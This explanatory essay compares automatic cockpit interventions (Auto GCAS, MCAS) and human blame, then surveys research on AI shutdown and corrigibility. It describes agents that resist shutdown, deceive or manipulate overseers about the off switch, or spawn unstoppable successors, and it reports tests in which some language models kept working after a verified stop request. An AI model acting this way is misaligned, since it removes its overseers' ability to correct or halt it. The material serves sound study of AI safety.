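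The designers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system becomes inactive if trying to prevent a collision might endanger the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. Preventing collisions is its main purpose but comes last in priority, because a pilot who is conscious and in control can usually manage without the system, and a false climb could cause an accident.

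Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how the system saved a student who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. The F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The aircraft then rolled upright and climbed by itself. In earlier tests, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure.

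The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and their counts depend on a judgment about what would have happened without it. The absence of crashes is harder to dispute. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* reports that no F-16 with the system had flown into the ground in more than eight years.

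Aircraft without the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) still crash into the ground. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot became disoriented in cloud at night over Michigan and died when the aircraft dived into a forest. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) concluded that the ground-avoidance warning would not have sounded, because the altimeter it relied on could not read the ground from such an extreme angle. Auto GCAS might not have saved the pilot. The aircraft had lost the satellite signal that the system needs, and because the system is designed not to intervene in uncertain cases, it could have stayed inactive.

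Pilots did not trust Auto GCAS immediately. According to National Academies slides on a field study, many pilots knew little about it in the first year, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. By the second year trust was moderate to high, mainly because the system had performed well. The video of the student's rescue was the turning point, though pilots were also increasingly worried about a new kind of nuisance activation.

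Demand for the system has since grown. After one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the head of the US Air Force to speed up installation, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, also acted without the pilots' approval. It moved the 737 MAX's tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, a badly aligned sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings soon after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it, and MCAS pushed it down again. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people. Five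 months later, a similar malfunction caused a 737 MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing 157, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air accident in October 2019, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises the nine contributing factors it listed. One was that MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one false reading could trigger it. Boeing had also assumed, following American regulators' guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that the crew faced a series of events they "did not understand or know how to resolve".

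The crew had little chance of understanding them. Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash* notes that neither the flight manual nor pilots' training mentioned MCAS. Pilots could disable it by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail surface. A different crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. But a crew that doesn't know what is pushing the nose down has to find that remedy while struggling to stay in the air.

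### What separates the two systems

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first built |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Almost no room left to escape the ground | One sensor showing too steep an angle |
| Sensing | Satellite position and terrain map, with checks on the system's health | A single sensor, with no comparison against a second |
| Length of intervention | One recovery, then control returns to the pilot | Repeated while the false reading lasted |
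| Override | Available to the pilot | Available, but activation could resume unless the crew cut the power |
| Users' knowledge | Pilots knew of it, though many understood it poorly at first | Absent from the manual and training |

Comparing two systems that differ in all these ways can't show how much each difference matters. But Boeing changed several of these features before the 737 MAX returned to service. It made MCAS compare two sensors, stay inactive if they disagreed, and act only once each time the angle became too steep. Boeing also limited the system's force so that pilots could always counter it with the control column, and added MCAS to their training.

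The two systems also took control from people in different situations. By the time Auto GCAS acts, the pilot has almost no chance of avoiding the crash, so it overrides little human judgment. The Lion Air pilots were awake and flying an aircraft that could still fly, and MCAS created the emergency. The case for giving a machine control is much stronger when the person can no longer act than when the person's actions merely conflict with the machine's calculations.

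The same test supports letting a car keep control at the roadworks if its driver does not respond and the car can still stop safely. The automatic stop in UN Regulation 157 works this way. The test would not justify ignoring an alert driver's steering because the car's camera had mistaken a seam in the tarmac for the edge of the lane.

### Who answers for the outcome

After an accident, attention usually turns to the person at the controls. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which Inagaki and Sheridan quote, has encouraged this by requiring drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". The two engineers warn that it may be unwise to blame someone who had almost no time to act just because the system gave that person full authority.

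The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the problem in the 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system. In the crash of Air France 447, one of Elish's examples, the pilots made serious errors, but focusing on those errors draws attention away from the cockpit design and training that left them unprepared.

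A rule that people always have the last word can make this worse, because it guarantees that someone is nominally in charge. It also gives manufacturers a poor incentive. The driver may take the blame if a car only sounds a warning and the driver fails to react, but the manufacturer probably will if the car brakes by itself and causes a collision. A company worried about lawsuits could therefore prefer the warning even where braking would save more lives.

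Limited control does not always excuse the person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although its software had failed to identify Herzberg correctly and the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, a safeguard against a driver's lapse, while the software was driving. Vasquez could have watched the road, but Uber had given one person a long, uneventful watch, which is a task people perform badly.

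Investigators can divide responsibility more accurately. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Lion Air investigation made 89 findings, covering the misaligned sensor, pilots' reporting and training, Boeing's design and the American regulator's oversight. With such a long list, responsibility may be shared so widely that nobody has to answer for anything in particular. Companies and lawmakers can reduce that risk by deciding in advance who answers for what.

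A fair starting principle is to hold people responsible for the decisions they had the time and information to make. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this to cars. While an approved system is driving, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. They lose this immunity if the car signals them to take over and they do not do so within the time allowed. The rule is therefore fair only if that time is long enough for a distracted person to understand what is happening on the road as well as take the wheel.

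For a system like Auto GCAS, the pilot would be responsible for switching it off without good reason, and its designers and the air force would be responsible for a climb it should not have made. Inagaki's idea of advance approval supports this division of responsibility, but only if the approval is informed. The Lion Air pilots never gave informed approval to MCAS, because nobody had told them it existed.

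## Why a machine would accept being stopped or overruled

A cruise control switches off when the driver brakes, and nothing in its design compares being on with being off. An AI agent with a goal chooses its actions by how much they advance that goal, and it can't advance the goal once someone has switched it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which it can't fetch if it is dead. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to avoid the off switch if it works out that staying on makes coffee more likely.

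Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that that argument is incomplete. It shows that staying on helps with one goal, but an agent can have several, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence, because the person may have noticed that the agent is about to do serious damage. Whether an agent resists therefore depends on its goals and on what it infers from the request, and researchers have tried to design both.

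### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such an agent meets at least four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
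- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

An agent that stopped on request but had already started a second agent that ignored such requests would fail the last requirement.

The researchers then tried to write goals for an agent with a shutdown button. The obvious approach gives the agent points for its ordinary task until someone presses the button, and points for shutting down afterwards. Suppose the task is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 2. The agent then gains 8 points by keeping people away from the button, perhaps by misleading them. If shutting down is worth 20 points, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming on purpose. The two values have to stay equal as the agent's prospects change.

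Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique automatically adjusts the values so that when someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives exactly what it would have expected otherwise. The agent therefore has no reason to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues found two faults in the version they studied. The agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't accept even a trivial inconvenience to keep its shutdown working. Also, if it writes software for construction machinery, it has no incentive to make the machines stop when it does.

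The other fault is that the agent has an incentive to get itself shut down whenever it is unlucky. For example, an agent betting on a coin might earn 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, an average of 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation for shutdown therefore rises to 10 points, and the agent expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands.

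Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception do not solve the problem, because the agent still gains by looking for forms of deception that the penalties don't cover. They wanted a system that never has an incentive to resist, but they knew of no design that achieved this. They also found shutdown hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it dropped the controls at once, but if it first had to dismantle everything, parts of it would need to keep running for days.

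### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty can give a robot an incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but does not know exactly what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the off switch; propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth zero.

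Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −8. If the person stops bad plans and allows good ones, then:

value of acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The difference of 3.2 is the harm the person is expected to prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan would do good or harm. The robot accepts the off switch because a press is evidence that the plan was bad. A switch that operated at random would provide no such evidence. If it stopped half of all plans regardless of merit, waiting would be worth only 1.4, and the robot would do better to act.

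Real people are somewhere between these extremes. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, some good plans stop and some bad ones go ahead:

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−8) × e = 6 − 9.2e

This falls to 2.8 when the error rate e is 3.2 ÷ 9.2, or about 35 per cent. Above that rate, the robot acts without the person. A fixed error rate is a simplification, since the people in the original model make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

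The robot's own confidence has a large effect on how many human mistakes it will tolerate:

| Robot's estimate that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain about what people want gains nothing by waiting for approval from a person who never makes mistakes, and does worse by waiting for approval from one who sometimes does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are fallible, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want.

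Sometimes a robot is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can already determine the right action, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

Designers can't secure deference by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose a plan worth proposing. In the researchers' calculations, the robot was most useful when it was calibrated, meaning that its uncertainty about people's preferences matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more plans to choose from. But people need an off switch most when the robot's estimates are wrong, and an overconfident robot has the least reason to let them use it.

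The game also leaves out the demand that being asked places on the person's attention, and Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that its main results depend on this omission. Because the off switch is the robot's only source of information in the game, the results don't cover a robot that could disable the switch, learn what the person wants in some other way, and then decide for itself.

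### Should a robot obey?

Obeying every order is a poor way for a robot to serve people's interests. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders as clues to what the person wants. If people sometimes give bad orders, the second robot can do better, provided its model of people is correct. For example, a car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

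The advantage comes entirely from disobedience, because a robot that follows an order does exactly as well as the order allows. In the simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only orders to do what it would have done anyway. Deference based on uncertainty is therefore temporary, like people's authority in Licklider's partnership.

The result changes if the robot's model of people is wrong. Suppose the model includes its owner's concern for speed and energy use but not for noise. When the owner orders the robot to take a slow, quiet route, it treats the order as a mistake and ignores it. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out something people cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more and still did well in the end. It is therefore safer for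 a robot to consider too many possible human motives than too few.

They also proposed a test in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often its own model would have led it to follow a first order. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should stay obedient. They advised aiming for robots that judge which orders to follow, but erring towards obedience while the models remain unreliable.

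Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises the more serious objection that the robot's goals may contain the error. In Carey's example, one robot in ten has a sign error that makes it count a loss of about 50 points as a gain of about 50. Half of these robots meet a situation where the error matters. They take the harmful action and ignore the order to stop, because the action looks best under their faulty goals whatever the person seems to want. The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 points across all cases, while the most anyone can gain is 2.

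Soares and colleagues had anticipated this with a grimmer example. A system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure what satisfies them, might test drugs on them to find out which work best. Even though it was uncertain and would try to learn from people, it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging.

Carey instead proposes programming the robot to shut down whenever a person orders it to, whatever its goals imply. The person can then earn 1 point from a sound robot and lose nothing to a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. Engineers would only have to verify one small piece of software instead of everything the robot believes about human values. But a robot that knows about the override may avoid situations in which the override works. In one version of the game, the faulty robot takes another route to the same harmful result.

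The off-switch theorem is still valid despite the objection, but what it guarantees is greatly limited. A shutdown button is there in case the designers have made a mistake, and the theorem assumes they have not made the kind of mistake that would make the button necessary.

### When the robot and the person know different things

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

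| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks permission but can't say which code it has. The person should refuse with version 1.0, since the average value is −1, and agree with version 2.0. The expected result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an expected result of (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Old code can do little harm, and the person now knows that a question means new code. The assistant acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

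If the assistant could say which code it had, the person could approve only the two good combinations, for an expected result of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. An agent that reports what it has found therefore has less reason to act alone.

Giving the person only part of the missing information is a less dependable way to make a machine defer. Researchers have constructed cases in which telling the person more, or letting the machine send a short message, made the machine's best strategy less deferential. Better explanations can improve the results that the person and machine achieve together and still weaken the machine's incentive to wait, so designers who care about both need to check deference as well as performance.

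### Putting deference above the task

If uncertainty can't guarantee deference, a designer could make deference a goal in its own right and rank it above the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores. In descending order of importance, they reward the agent for:

1. waiting for the person's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
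3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions that close off future options
5. doing the task well.

The weights on the scores are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer, which is possible because the task score has an upper limit. Nayebi proves that an agent with accurate scores will always wait when it can. If developers can only approximate the scores, he proves that the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on the size of their errors. The scores are separate because, as Nayebi also proves, an agent that maximises a single running total of reward cannot meet all of Soares's requirements in every setting.

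With deference ranked first, a mistake about which outcomes are good, like Carey's sign error, can no longer lead the agent to override a stop order, though a mistake about what counts as deferring still could. The ranking also has a practical drawback, because an agent that always waits for permission will send so many approval requests that people learn to click through them.

Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent, one that accepts every correction, can still do harm on balance, for instance because the person approves bad plans. The proof that the five scores benefit people assumes an overseer who always stops the agent when stopping is the better choice. Experiments on vigilance suggest that this is a lot to expect of a person.

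In work cited by *The Law of Stop* (2026), Alessio Benavoli and colleagues argue that deference should count for more than the task, and that the gap needed to rule out evading shutdown "should be infinitely larger" than anything the task can offer. Otherwise, a valuable enough task could justify resisting.

Other proposals change the agent's incentive to stay on. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) suggests an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system has no reason to protect itself, but it might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can solve this problem.

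The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes instead that agents have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained such agents in simple grid games. The agents choose each game length equally often and collect as many coins as they can in the time they get. Thorstad objects that this can waste a great deal. If a two-step game offers one coin and a five-step game offers a thousand, the agent still picks the short game half the time. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments have not established that they would resist when a catastrophe was at stake.

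### What developers ask of their models

Companies that build language models write down how their models should behave and train them to behave that way. *Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgment during the current period of AI development. According to the chapter *Being Broadly Safe*, accepting oversight means not actively undermining properly authorised people who act as a check on AI, for example by telling it to stop, but it "does not mean blind obedience, including towards Anthropic".

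OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to follow a chain of command that includes the Spec itself and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's aim but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

The two companies therefore give their models different reasons to accept a stop. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and to see why a good agent in its position would respect oversight. OpenAI wants its models to follow legitimate instructions without acting on a grand purpose of their own. In a comment on *Claude’s new constitution*, a reader on the forum LessWrong describes this as a choice between a virtuous AI and a corrigible one. The comment reports a worry that a virtuous AI with long-term goals might conclude that it has to subvert human control for the greater good, whereas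 a model that only carries out today's instructions has less reason to. The opposite worry is that a model without good values offers little resistance when the people instructing it are dangerous.

### Uncertainty or training

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want. It should therefore accept being switched off even in situations its designers never imagined. But this reason weakens as the robot grows more confident, and it disappears if the robot is wrongly certain. Training a model to defer avoids this problem, at least in principle, because the model should stop even when it is sure it is right.

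Training is limited because developers can cover only some of the situations a model will meet. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar analysed a simplified case in which a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that fits its training. They showed that in some new situations, most of those sets of goals would give the agent reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that today's models do not learn this way. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes, and a model that has learned to comply with requests to stop may likewise comply in unfamiliar cases.

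That reply is plausible, but it shows only that the lesson can carry over. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an influential argument by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, that corrigibility might even strengthen itself. If training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown, corrigibility could become stable, so that a model returns to it after small errors. But a model might instead learn to protect whatever goals it already has, and no result so far shows which will happen.

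Trained deference also falls short of Carey's verified override. Developers instil it with the same imperfect methods they use for the model's other behaviour, so they can't inspect it as they would a few lines of code. They still need a way to cut off the model from outside, which works only as long as the model is neither able nor inclined to get round it.

### Whether a good agent should refuse

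Many philosophers would say that a good agent does not do wrong just because someone tells it to. If so, a machine that always defers cannot be good, and a machine with good values will sometimes refuse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. It considers designing corrigible agents that resist misuse an unsolved problem.

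Part of the difficulty disappears once we distinguish refusing to act from refusing to stop. If an agent won't delete the only copy of the accounts, its user can still delete the files by hand or give the job to someone else. If it won't stop deleting them, the user can no longer choose to keep them. An agent can therefore decline wrongful orders and remain corrigible, as long as it doesn't interfere when people correct it or turn it off.

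The hard cases are those where stopping is the wrong thing to do. A thief might order a security system to shut down, or a panicking manager might halt a machine that is keeping a patient alive. An agent that resisted would sometimes be right, but people often can't tell an agent that resists for good reasons from one with a sign error in its goals, since both are confident and can explain themselves. Until people can tell the difference, a policy of accepting authorised stops is likely to prevent more harm than it causes, even though a good machine will occasionally stop when it should have carried on. Where stopping is known to be dangerous, as with an aircraft about to hit the ground, people can approve an exception in advance.

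Anthropic similarly argues that accepting this minimal oversight, for now, is "what a good person would do" in Claude's position. The justification would weaken if people learned to verify a machine's values.

The problem is harder when a machine is far more capable than its overseers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes the paradox of an agent that accepts constraints it could overcome. Either the agent values accepting them, which assumes that developers have already aligned it, or some barrier holds it however clever it becomes, and nobody has demonstrated such a barrier. The paper leaves open another possibility, that the agent might reason its way to endorsing the constraints because it needs people's trust.

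### How current models compare

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, compared seven recent models and found that resistance was uncommon when the models could verify who had asked them to stop, but that none complied every time. The results for one group of tasks show how much verification matters:

| Model | Did not stop, sender verifiable | Did not stop, sender not verifiable | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
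|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The middle column reflects caution as well as resistance, because a model that can't tell who is asking has some reason to be suspicious. Fable 5 kept working in 23 per cent of the cases where it couldn't tell, but it was also very hard to stop with an unauthorised request. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for anyone, which makes it closer to submissive than corrigible. A reliable way to check the sender reduces the need to choose between ignoring legitimate requests and obeying unauthorised ones.

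It does not remove all resistance. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway. Some of these cited unfinished work, the same reason the coffee-fetching robot would have, though a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. Even the lowest rates matter when there are many agents. On another group of tasks, Fable 5 failed to stop in 0.1 per cent of cases, which would mean about ten failures a year for a company that stopped its agents 10,000 times in that year. The comparison did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.
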